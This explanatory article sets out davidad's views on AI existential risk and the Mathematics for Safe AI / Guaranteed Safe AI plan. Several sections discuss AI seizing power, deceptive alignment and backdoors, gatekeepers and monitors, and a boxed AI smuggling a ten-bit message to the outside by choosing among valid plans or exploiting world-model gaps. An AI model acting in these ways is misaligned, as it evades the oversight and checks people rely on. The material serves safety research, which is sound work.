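# David "davidad" Dalrymple's views on AI risk and the Mathematics for Safe AI thesis

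## Who davidad is and how davidad came to see AI as an existential risk

David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, is a software engineer and AI safety researcher. In 2022 davidad proposed that a powerful AI system should act in the world only when its plans come with a mathematical proof of safety. The proposal became the basis of Safeguarded AI, a £59m research programme that davidad led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA named the wider field Mathematics for Safe AI. Since 2012 davidad has changed position more than once on how dangerous AI is, and one of those positions led to the 2022 proposal.

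According to Dalrymple's curriculum vitae, davidad earned a master's degree at MIT at 16, the youngest person ever to receive a graduate degree there. After that, davidad began doctorates in AI at MIT under Marvin Minsky and in biophysics at Harvard, but finished neither. The Harvard doctorate led to an attempt to reproduce the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, in software. Larry Page of Google and Peter Thiel of PayPal funded that work with personal grants, according to Protocol Labs' *David Dalrymple*.

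After working at Twitter, davidad worked half-time from 2017 to 2023 at Protocol Labs, a company that builds decentralised internet software, and co-invented Filecoin, a cryptocurrency that pays people to store other people's files. One report from that period describes how a storage provider can prove that it keeps a separate physical copy of some data, rather than passing off one copy as several. The customer can check the proof without having to trust the provider. In davidad's later plan, an AI supplies the proof, and people check it instead of trusting the AI.

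From 2021 to 2023 davidad also held a research fellowship at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. There davidad first studied metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, "with an eye toward aligning AIs with moral truth (in case that exists)". Later work there on safety engineering led to the Open Agency Architecture, the first version of the plan for AI under proof.

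ARIA is a public body that funds research and development, sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £800m to spend over four years, according to the University of Glasgow's *Prof Mark Symes appointed as ARIA programme director* (2023). ARIA works in "opportunity spaces", which are broad areas it considers important and under-explored. ARIA's *How we work* describes programmes as multi-year research efforts that a Programme Director builds and funds within one of these spaces.

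Nearly 400 people applied to be ARIA's first Programme Directors, and the first question on the application form was what they would do with up to £50m. ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) named davidad as one of the eight chosen. After almost three years in the post, davidad became a technical adviser in spring 2026, and Nora Ammann took over as the programme turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as a normal part of having fixed-term posts, while ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes it as davidad's decision. Later in 2026, ARIA regrouped its work under seven new opportunity spaces, which do not include Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* page now lists Safeguarded AI under "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

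### Existential risk, testing and proof

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or some other unrecoverable loss. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case that AI poses such a risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these premises. In 2012, davidad already expected superintelligent machines, so davidad's changes of mind since then all concern the second premise.

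Most arguments for the second premise rely on misalignment, which occurs when a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any malice. Misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI does exactly what a person wants and that person wants to cause harm.

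Engineers usually gain confidence in a system by testing it, but tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A program that receives two 64-bit whole numbers and returns the larger has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, so checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Random sampling helps only somewhat. If a system passes n independent random tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so getting that bound down to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. The bound also holds only if real use brings the same mix of cases as the tests did, and that condition fails when an AI gains new abilities or meets a situation nobody thought of.

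Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, in a form a computer can check. For the program above, a two-line proof covers all 2^128 cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, which is correct. Otherwise it returns the second, which is also correct.

The proof still covers only the property someone wrote down, and it rests on assumptions, such as that the processor compares numbers correctly. "Does no serious harm" is much harder to write down than "returns the larger number", because stating it mathematically requires a description of the world in which the harm would happen. Proofs have also traditionally taken a great deal of expert labour. ARIA gives the resulting gap as the reason for its programme: AI agents now write software far faster than people can, and the ability to verify that software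 has not kept up.

### From 2012 to AlphaGo

In April 2012 davidad, then 20, joined a discussion of AI risk on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early debate on the subject took place. davidad summed up by writing, "I'm just not worried about AI risk".

The main target was the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any degree of intelligence could serve any goal. The paperclip maximiser depends on this thesis, and davidad tried to show that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not exist. It would realise that there might be better ways of making paperclips than its own. To find them, it would have to build modified versions of itself and see what they came up with. But a modified version might no longer care about paperclips and be pretending otherwise to win its maker's approval. A maximiser that took this risk would probably not remain one for long, but refusing it would mean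 falling behind AIs that evolved faster.

Other forum members were unconvinced. One pointed out that human intelligence already serves goals that evolution never prepared it for, such as playing chess and making cars. Another said that the way goals and intelligence are entangled in humans is weak evidence about designed machines. The dilemma also arises only if the machine cannot know what its successors will do. A machine that could prove its successors kept the goal would not face it. Davidad later wanted people to have a similar kind of proof about AI.

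In 2012, davidad's lack of worry about AI rested partly on a forecast and partly on a value judgement. davidad prized technological progress for its own sake and doubted that people had the authority to judge the values of a far more advanced civilisation. If machines gradually replaced humanity, which most people would call a catastrophe, davidad was prepared to count that as an improvement. davidad admitted at the time to being heavily biased by a love of technology.

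In Vals and davidad's 2026 dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad described the old view as a belief in a "natural attractor in mind-space". On this view, sufficiently developed minds drift towards a shared value system that prizes something like sophistication, and superintelligences that followed it would do better than ones tied to human values. In 2012 davidad had also used the phrase for a danger, writing that the best argument for worrying was the existence of brilliant but deranged people, because mental illness might be an attractor too.

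davidad dates the change to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. The match suggested to davidad that "dangerous strategic capabilities" could develop without wisdom, and without any values beyond a very narrow goal. The paperclip maximiser began to look like a coherent idea.

One Go match is weak evidence about general intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, while the 2012 argument was about minds able to reflect on their goals and rebuild themselves. But the match did undercut the assumption that a machine good at long-range strategy would also develop a broad outlook. It may not have been the only cause of davidad's change of view. In the summer of 2015 davidad was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had long warned of catastrophe from superhuman AI. Dalrymple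 sums up the visit as "Caught up on AI safety".

### AI Neorealism

In December 2022 davidad published five posts on LessWrong in less than two weeks. The fourth, *AI Neorealism*, is the fullest statement of the view that AI is an existential risk. It concerns catastrophes "from which Earth-originating life could never recover" and lists five ways AI might cause one.

- People could use AI to destroy the world or to take permanent control of it. A system that only answers questions might be enough.
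- An AI could seize power on its own account. It might push the objective its designers wrote down to a disastrous extreme, or training might produce, to everyone's surprise, a system with goals of its own.
- AI could squeeze people out of the economy. Through a long series of individually innocent transactions it would come to own nearly all the means of production, and humanity would lose its say over the future without any use of force.
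- AI could learn to produce words or images that reliably make people adopt its goals. Training a system to win human approval might lead there.
- AI-enabled armies could drift into a war of pre-emptive strikes. This becomes likelier if new weapons favour the attacker and if AIs cannot make each other credible promises.

Partial success in alignment could make the last item worse. An AI that always accepts correction from its owners cannot bind itself to a promise, because the owners may order it to break the promise.

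davidad did not try to block the five routes one at a time. The post instead makes what it calls a quasi-worst-case assumption about training. Training searches for a function, a rule from inputs to outputs, that scores well on a training objective. Many different functions may reach the same top score, because they agree on everything in the training data and differ elsewhere. Suppose two systems give the same helpful answers to every training question, and one of them would also sabotage a power grid if it ever got access to the controls. If no training case includes such access, the score cannot tell them apart. davidad assumes that training always breaks such ties in the worst way. Write L(f) for the training loss of a function f, and H(f) for the existential harm f could do across the class of worlds in which somebody might run it. The assumption is then that training delivers, among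 all functions with the lowest L, the one with the highest H. On this assumption a perfect training score is no evidence of safety outside the training data.

The word "quasi" means that the pessimism is limited. The function is the worst one for a whole class of possible worlds and doesn't have to fit the actual world in detail, so developers can still protect themselves by hiding concrete facts about the world from a powerful model. The assumption concerns only what the function outputs on unfamiliar inputs and leaves aside whether a deceptive agent is "hiding inside" the network.

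This may be too gloomy, since real networks do not break ties at random or out of malice. They have inductive biases, tendencies to learn some kinds of function rather than others, which researchers can study. davidad replied that these biases might change abruptly as networks grow, in something like a phase transition, in which case findings about today's systems would not carry over to later ones. That is possible, but it makes the position very hard to refute by observation, since no record of good behaviour can rule out a later change. Anyone who accepts the reply will want guarantees that hold outside the training data, and the post names some candidate methods. One is to build a guarantee into the training objective, for example that the system will shut down within a set time with very high probability. Another is model checking, which examines every state a system can reach.

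In the post, davidad then asked what strategy would produce an AI "that helps us ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that causes an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. Many researchers ask how to build an AI that has human values or does whatever its operators specify, but davidad thought both questions were probably beside the point in the time available. His aim was narrower than building a perfectly good AI, and it left the larger questions about values for people to settle afterwards.

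A strategy must also be one that AI decision-makers would adopt. Under the post's test, it must be a "strong Pareto improvement" over what would otherwise happen, meaning roughly that every member of a coalition of these decision-makers comes out ahead. The coalition must be large enough to put the strategy into effect, approximately a weighted majority, and each member judges by its own actual preferences, assuming it is as well informed as is feasible. davidad was optimistic that negotiators could agree on such a strategy once somebody had worked one out, even if the safe systems performed somewhat worse than unsafe rivals. A strategy that failed the test would need "unrealistic governance victories". This is a sensible test of what powerful actors might accept, but the post presents it as a test of goodness, which is odd because it leaves out people who make no decisions about AI. Their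 interests are covered only by the word "ethically" in the main question.

The Open Agency Architecture, davidad's proposal for a strategy of this kind, appeared five days later.

### Policy in 2023

In July 2023 davidad published draft rules to prevent a "lab leak", an accident in which a model does harm during training. The rules depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Above a lower limit, the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors would monitor the training run, test the model for dangerous abilities along the way, and have the power to pause it. Above a higher limit, the Horizon threshold, training would be illegal unless a supermajority of an international expert board and every participating country agreed to an exception.

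Developers could evade the thresholds by splitting one huge training run into several smaller ones, or by having a big model write the training data for a small one. To close these loopholes, davidad wanted to count every computation in a model's ancestry back to before September 2021, including those behind any model that supplied training data. Both thresholds would rise a little every day so that ending a pause would not cause a sudden jump in capability. The expert board could vote to lower them quickly if somebody found a way to get more out of the same compute.

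Regulators in the United States and the European Union adopted simpler thresholds of this type. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as the best first filter available, because compute tracks capability and outsiders can verify it. The paper concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Neither set of thresholds amounted to davidad's default ban, which would have required the kind of governance victory that *AI Neorealism* had called unrealistic seven months before.

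For a while in 2023, international cooperation on AI safety may have seemed more achievable. The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Whittaker, in *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit*, counts 28 governments that signed its declaration, including the United States and China. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI and on the need to work together. davidad attended, was "heavily in favour of international governance", and, according to Vals and davidad, "made some strong speeches there". By January 2026 that hope had mostly gone. davidad said that governments had lost interest in AI safety and cooperation, and that progress in openly available models and in China's chip industry meant dangerous capabilities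 would spread whatever regulators did.

In 2025 davidad's assessment of the risk from AI itself changed again.

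## The plan to prove an AI system safe against a formal model of the world

In December 2022, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do at once: describing the world and what people want from it, planning against that description, and acting in real time. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is loosely similar in that it learns a model of a game and searches for moves within it. In davidad's proposal, people can read and correct the model, unlike MuZero's, and an AI's plan is carried out only with a proof that its consequences, according to the model, are acceptable.

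The best argument for this arrangement is that people wouldn't have to understand an AI's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if a computer could check that policy against a model they did understand. A useful neural network will always be too large for anyone to fully understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, though, while nobody can write down how to play at a superhuman level. davidad expected the same to hold more widely, so that people could understand a model of how things work without understanding the policy.

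This plan was davidad's second choice. He wrote in a comment under the post that he would have preferred AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he feared that somebody would build AI of human-level generality before anyone knew how to make it virtuous.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to Guaranteed Safe AI

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, traces the name "open agency" to the researcher Eric Drexler. An agency in this sense is more like an international organisation than a single agent with its own goals, because many people and limited AI services work together in it.

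In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (August 2023), davidad explains how the plan is meant to address thirteen standard difficulties. One is that human values are hard to write down, so davidad would specify only the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water. Another is that an AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, so davidad would replace the shutdown button with a shutdown timer.

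In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the November 2023 opportunity space document that made the case for funding, Dalrymple argued from two Go games that testing would not be enough. In the first, AlphaGo's 37th move shocked professional players, which showed that an AI can reach situations outside human experience. In the second, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine beat a program considered stronger than AlphaGo, using a trick in which the program fails to notice that a ring of its own stones is about to be captured. A superhuman record therefore does not rule out gross failures. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar formal methods, though the yearly number had grown from about three in 2018 to 30 in 2023. The Go games are good evidence against relying on tests, but not evidence that proof is feasible, and Dalrymple acknowledged that verifying a fully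 general AI might be impossible. He proposed instead to use such an AI to produce specifications, and then provable solutions, for particular tasks.

In ARIA's first programme thesis, published in February 2024, davidad proposed an engineering project to build the architecture. He introduced the gatekeeper, set out a workflow for building one, and described the demonstrations that would count as success.

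*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) then placed the plan in a wider family of approaches. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Nora Ammann, who later took over the programme. An approach belongs to the family if it has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that together yield a quantitative guarantee. The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. For verifiers, level 0 gives no guarantee, level 4 automatically tests the system with adversarial inputs, and level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The paper calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees. The wider family leaves room for partial successes, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, even if the full plan turns out to be too hard.

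### From the world model to a working system

AI systems of roughly human ability first draft the world model from scientific papers, measurements and engineering drawings. Human experts review each change, much as programmers review one another's code. Some of the AIs search for sequences of events that the model allows but an expert would find very surprising, since these may point to a mistake. The model doesn't have to describe everything at the finest scale. It must include the chemistry when a robot is carrying out a chemistry experiment, because something could explode, but it can usually leave out the molecules when the same robot is tidying a room.

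People are harder to model than robots. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable model that also predicted human behaviour accurately would itself amount to a general AI. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them.

Stakeholders then negotiate the specification. AI assistants help them express their wishes in the language of the world model, and look for outcomes that satisfy the current wording but that people would hate. In one example from ARIA's thesis, the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been fine had it done nothing must stay below one in 10,000. Where stakeholders disagree, a program calculates a bargain between them. davidad's proposed fallback, if there was no bargain, was to let one randomly chosen party decide everything. A commenter on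 the list of core problems objected that a few fanatics who wanted an AI to torture heretics could then extract large concessions from everyone else, because even a small chance of that outcome is so terrible. The objection is a good one, and it applies more to the choice of fallback than to bargaining itself.

davidad rejected the simpler approach of asking people whether they approve of the AI's plans, because human judgements are inconsistent and a very capable AI trained to win approval may learn to fool the judges. His plan uses human reactions to simulated outcomes only to find safety properties that the specification has left out.

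With the model and specification in place, a much stronger AI can go to work, possibly a "strongly superhuman" one. It trains a policy inside a simulator that looks for ways the policy could go wrong, and it searches for a proof that the policy meets the specification. The task has to have limits, or the search will favour policies that seize power. *A list of core AI safety problems* works through these limits in detail:

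- If the AI scores better the more certain it makes success, extra power always helps a little, so the score should stop rising at some reasonable probability, such as 98%.
- The score should depend on the whole course of events, including the AI's actions, because a score for the final state alone would let the end justify the means.
- The score should fall as events depart from what would have happened without powerful AI.

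The last rule penalizes an AI when the world departs from a forecast, which gives it a reason to control people so that they behave as forecast. To address this danger, davidad proposed making the model deliberately agnostic about human decisions, so that there is no single forecast to enforce. Leaving people alone should then be the best way to limit the largest possible departure. A commenter asked how to define "departure" so that an AI could still do useful work, but the discussion produced no definition.

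Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the policy, because it must supply a proof certificate that a small program checks. This checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can verify it by hand. Clever guesses from the AI can speed up the search but cannot make a false proof pass. The whole process would run in a verified, isolated computing environment, so the AI could not attack the checker.

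If the proof passes and the stakeholders agree that the benefits justify the remaining risk, the gatekeeper lets the policy perform its task for a limited time. Monitors compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm if the two disagree. Switching the AI off could be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the system also needs a backup controller. In one design that the thesis cites, a verifier confirms before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over, which can still recover because the previous check confirmed it.

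### Credal sets and the guarantee

An engineer may have long enough records to estimate reliably how often a type of transformer fails. Nobody has comparable records for how consumers will respond to a new electricity tariff, and an invented probability would hide that ignorance. A credal set represents this kind of uncertainty by including every probability distribution that remains plausible. It is convex, which means that it also contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

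Write C for the credal set, π for the policy, φ for the safety specification and ε for the largest acceptable risk. The guarantee is then:

max P(π violates φ) ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over every distribution P in C.

In an invented example, an AI controller runs a regional power grid, and the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a blackout over the next year. Engineers have three models of the grid, which differ in how consumers behave in a cold spell. The controller's blackout risk is 0.2% in the first model, 0.5% in the second and 1.5% in the third. The average is about 0.73%, so someone who weights the models equally would approve the controller. But it fails under the credal-set rule, which uses the worst case of 1.5%.

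Equal weights are no better justified here than other weights. If the third model gets more than about 57% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the average fails too. With the worst-case rule, the engineers avoid an argument about weights that no evidence can settle. They can gather data to rule out the third model, or train a controller that copes better with cold spells.

The set contains infinitely many mixtures of the three models, but the engineers have to check only three. Give the models weights a, b and c, which are at least zero and add up to 1. The blackout risk under the mixture is

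0.2a + 0.5b + 1.5c (in per cent),

and this can never exceed 1.5, because each of the three numbers is at most 1.5. The same reasoning works for any set made of mixtures of finitely many models: the worst case always occurs at one of the extreme models.

This assumes that one model, or one fixed mixture, governs the whole year. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition is stricter because it allows a set of distributions for each state and action, so the worst model can change from one moment to the next. Suppose one model assigns a 1% risk to the morning and none to the afternoon, and another does the reverse. Each gives a 1% risk for the day. If conditions follow the first model until noon and the second afterwards, the day's risk is 1.99%. Checking the extreme models still works, but the verifier has to do it at every step.

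A barrier certificate, one of the kinds of proof the thesis lists, can handle this. It assigns each state of the grid a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any blackout. The score must also not be expected to rise at the next step, whichever extreme model applies. If the grid starts with a score of 0.008, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is then at most 0.8%. A higher probability would push the expected score above 0.008, which the third condition forbids. Finding a suitable score may take great ingenuity, but checking one means confirming the three conditions. A real grid has infinitely many possible states, so a checker would also have to divide them into finitely many regions and bound the score in each.

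These guarantees are relative to the set of models, so Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for error in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most one in a million at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over 10,000 steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. The one-in-a-million figure can't be proved and has to come from evidence about the world.

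### Why a proof would exclude deception

A system might behave well in testing because it recognises the test, and cause harm later. Researchers call one version of this deceptive alignment. A system might also learn the wrong goal by accident, or carry a backdoor, a trigger that somebody planted and testers may have no practical way to find.

As in *AI Neorealism*, davidad focused on harmful behaviour rather than the reasons for it. A proof that a policy meets the specification in every situation the model allows rules out violations from any cause. If a controller would sabotage the grid on one particular date, and the model includes dates, no valid proof of its safety exists. Nobody has to work out what the controller "wants" or interpret its internals, because the checker covers the entire network, including the parts people don't understand.

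An AI could still cause harm by a route that neither the model nor the specification includes. A commenter who restated the plan explained how credal sets were supposed to help. For any dangerous policy, the set should contain at least one model in which the harm is visible, so that the policy fails the worst-case test. But the set must not be so wide that every useful policy fails too. The commenter thought much of the plan's difficulty lay in finding such a set, and that if the idea worked, a toy example should be able to show it. The commenter said davidad agreed and had such an example on a list of things to demonstrate.

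davidad gave a related answer about persuasion. A superintelligent AI might talk people into almost anything, so the plan accepts only one kind of argument from it: a proof that a given policy satisfies the specification. Such an argument contains no claims about what people ought to value. Somebody could still misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language, and for that danger davidad relied on governance.

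### The four hypotheses

The 2022 post listed four things that would have to be true for the plan to work. One, the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, is that people can train a world model accurate enough to help end the acute risk period, and that human experts can collectively understand it as well as they understand existing science. davidad thought this would mostly mean consolidating known science, and that the new ingenuity would go into engineering. According to Kolly and Segerie, the model would have to cover quantum chemistry and everything above it, but not unsolved physics, because a policy that passed the check would avoid risky physics experiments. davidad expected the project to be among the largest in the history of science, but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider.

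The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that there is a set of features people can understand that can feasibly be kept near zero, and that keeping them there would make existential safety very likely. The features describe kinds of harm or interference. Kolly and Segerie report davidad's analogy that one can protect people's ears by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

davidad hoped to define many of these features through "boundaries", an idea that the researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had worked on. The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a thing from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A person's skin and senses are a rough example. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad's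 stated aim was to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

Boundaries fit some harms much better than others. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes davidad as expecting them to cover violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but probably not cancer, which develops within it. Surgery also crosses the boundary, but with the patient's consent, so it should not count as a harm. davidad thought that Critch's more ambitious "boundary protocols" might deal with consent, but did not see how to work out the mathematics. Clean air and water would need separate rules.

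The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that a verified checker, with AI speeding up the search, could establish useful bounds on what a trained policy will do. This would also have to become possible soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to gain by switching to the plan. Kolly and Segerie cite rapid progress in the size of networks that the best methods could verify, from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. But most of these proofs concern a network's output over a limited range of inputs, and work on policies that act over time had reached only simple environments such as Atari games. davidad did not expect existing methods to scale well without powerful AI to help find the certificates.

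The *time-bounded optimisation thesis* is that training can produce capable systems that stop on schedule and do not lock the world into an irreversible state. One way to do this is to use a reward that turns negative after a deadline. davidad was "pretty confident" of this, and suggested that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy a time limit of some decades.

davidad called all four plausible and argued that if any of them failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be a flop and not a catastrophe. That is convincing for model checking, because without a proof the policy never leaves the box. A gap in the specification is different. The proof can succeed despite the gap, so safety then depends on reviewers noticing it.

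### Three technical areas and a demonstration

ARIA's first thesis divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to address a common objection to the plan. The first, Scaffolding, was meant to address the objection that nobody can state formally what real-world safety means. It would build a mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs; software to store and check them; and an interface for experts without mathematical training. The language had to let models from different fields work together, so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a model of the power grid.

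The machine learning area would adapt frontier models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. The goal was a controller that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation, handled adverse events better and had a proven bound on risk. Most of this work would stay secret, because methods that make an AI reliably meet any specification would also help someone with a harmful one. In a later revision, ARIA planned to make a single award to one institution and accepted some estimates that approach the correct value only as computation increases.

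The applications area would apply the result in fields such as electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks. A good candidate was a problem that scientists already understood in principle but that was hard because it had many interacting parts, and for which an existing method offered a baseline to beat. The programme needed at least one proof of concept in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA has since narrowed the programme to tools and their use in cybersecurity.

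Although a better-run power grid would do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe, the demonstration mattered because it might persuade governments and AI companies that they could restrict superhuman AI to use behind gatekeepers without giving up too much. To show how, davidad built a small game-theoretic model in which two players each choose between this safe route and mainstream AI development. The model assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe on the mainstream route and 0.6% on the safe one. The payoff is 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI and avoiding a catastrophe, and 0 for a catastrophe.

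The thesis assumed that most people expected the safe route to take 30 years and to yield 3% of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime. On those figures, each player gets a payoff of about 0.23 if both take the safe route and 0.28 if both race, so neither has a reason to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to bring the true figures to about 10 years and 17%. Each player would then get 0.66 if both took the safe route. If only one raced, that player would get 0.51 and the other 0.08. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice for a player who is confident that the other will cooperate too. Certificates that rivals could check for themselves were meant to help give them that confidence.

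This result depends heavily on the 50% figure, which davidad chose as the least confident assumption available and did not estimate from evidence. If the players put the risk of mainstream AI below about a third and the other numbers stay the same, racing against a cautious rival has a better expected outcome than joining it, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A successful demonstration would therefore not have been enough unless the players also believed that the alternative was very dangerous.

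## Objections to the plan and how events changed it

In early 2025 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replied to its critics. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) mainly addresses Andrew Dickson, who had written a long essay on the limits of formal verification, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, but thought many papers on AI safety promised too much. Ammann argued that the plan deserved serious investment and that no objection so far had shown otherwise, without claiming that it would succeed.

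### A proof holds only of the model

Hatfield-Dodds argued that the plan only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds suggested that it might be better to list the dangers directly and ask why each one would or wouldn't happen. davidad had once made much the same criticism of Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI. By 2022 davidad had come to agree with Russell that people could make good enough models of the world, though probably only by using credal sets to represent what they don't know.

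Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A sound overapproximation includes every outcome that can really happen, and perhaps some that can't, so if none of the outcomes it includes is harmful, nothing that really happens will be harmful.

Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body in molecular detail. Ammann answered that a much smaller calculation would be enough. It would model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius for each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether that pair could let the virus in. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann conceded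 that a full defence system of this kind is beyond current abilities. The test also covers only one kind of harm, since DNA can code for a toxin without helping any virus into a cell.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a simpler approach in a comment under Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything else. This is far more realistic to prove, because the board would be responsible for getting the biology right and the proof would not have to cover it.

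Dickson also thought the plan's supporters were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's science and technology lead, replied that the approach aims for a quantifiable failure rate. Dickson's misunderstanding is understandable because the approach has "guaranteed" in its name, and one commenter who works on the approach called the name a misnomer.

Requiring only that a model be sound meets the objection that it must be perfect, but doesn't show how to recognise a sound model. Ammann's example of a successful simplification is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but nobody has proved how much the springs' behaviour can differ from that of real rubber. This is acceptable in table tennis because losing an occasional point doesn't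 matter. Ammann therefore limits the approach to fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. The limit is sensible, though it leaves out much of what people use AI for.

### Who can write or check the specification?

In the comments under the 2022 post, davidad responded to the objection that people don't have a formal specification of their wishes in their heads and are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He answered that the specification need only limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as everyone being able to keep at least their previous standard of living. He cited laws as a precedent, since increasingly formal rules about what is definitely bad seem to have reduced bad things overall through history. As evidence that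 people could check a long specification, he said that at least three people had reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. He added that AI assistants could help, but that people would still have to understand the specification themselves because language models often say things that aren't true.

Law and code review are weaker precedents than they look. Laws work partly because judges interpret them in cases the drafters never imagined, whereas a proof checker applies the wording as it stands. Reviewed code still contains bugs, and engineers fix many of them after users run into them. These precedents are good evidence that people can improve a long formal text through use, but poor evidence that people can get one right before a very powerful system acts on it. davidad's time limits on each deployment would help, as long as people can recover from the first mistakes.

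Ammann added that a written specification can at least be inspected, whereas when a company trains a model on a list of principles, it isn't clear how they will affect the model's behaviour. But a commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, or build a sound model of human psychology to check this against. Ammann had given the ability to exploit people as one reason to keep such AIs behind a gatekeeper. The plan addresses this by controlling what the AI can send out of its box.

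### The search for a policy

The commenter who restated the plan in 2022, probably Nate Soares of MIRI, used a well-known test problem in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without any other large effect on the world. Under davidad's plan, the task becomes proving a theorem that a given policy does this with high probability in every model in the set. The commenter saw two difficulties. Finding such a policy is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", meaning an AI with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. Also, anything able to find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

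davidad's answer to the first difficulty was that the AI doing the search needn't be aligned, because a checker rejects false proofs whoever writes them. That leaves one way out of the box. If 1,024 different plans all pass the check, the AI can send a ten-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann proposed to require a second proof, that the solution is the only one. The AI can then either give the answer or decline to, which is one bit. Most engineering problems have many good solutions, so this may be hard to arrange, and Ammann's fallback is to put an upper limit on how much information the choice can carry.

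The second difficulty is more serious, because an AI that searches for the highest-scoring policy can end up selecting one that exploits a mistake in the world model. Suppose, for illustration, that one policy in 1,000 does harm that the model cannot represent. A policy picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If an AI instead examines 10,000 policies and keeps the one with the highest score, about ten of the 10,000 will be harmful, and they may well score best because they can take shortcuts whose harm the model leaves out. If harmful policies always score best, the chance of ending up with one is above 99.9%, even though every proof is correct. Credal sets help only if at least one model in the set can represent the harm.

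In 2022 davidad expected a checker to cover an entire policy network, but Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Some tools make the task easier by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but their conclusions may not hold for the real network. Ammann largely agreed, and replied that the guarantees concern the formal world model, which might contain small neural networks but nothing close to the size of a frontier system. In this version of the plan, the large AI only makes proposals, and whatever carries them out has to be small enough to verify.

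### Would a mistake show before deployment?

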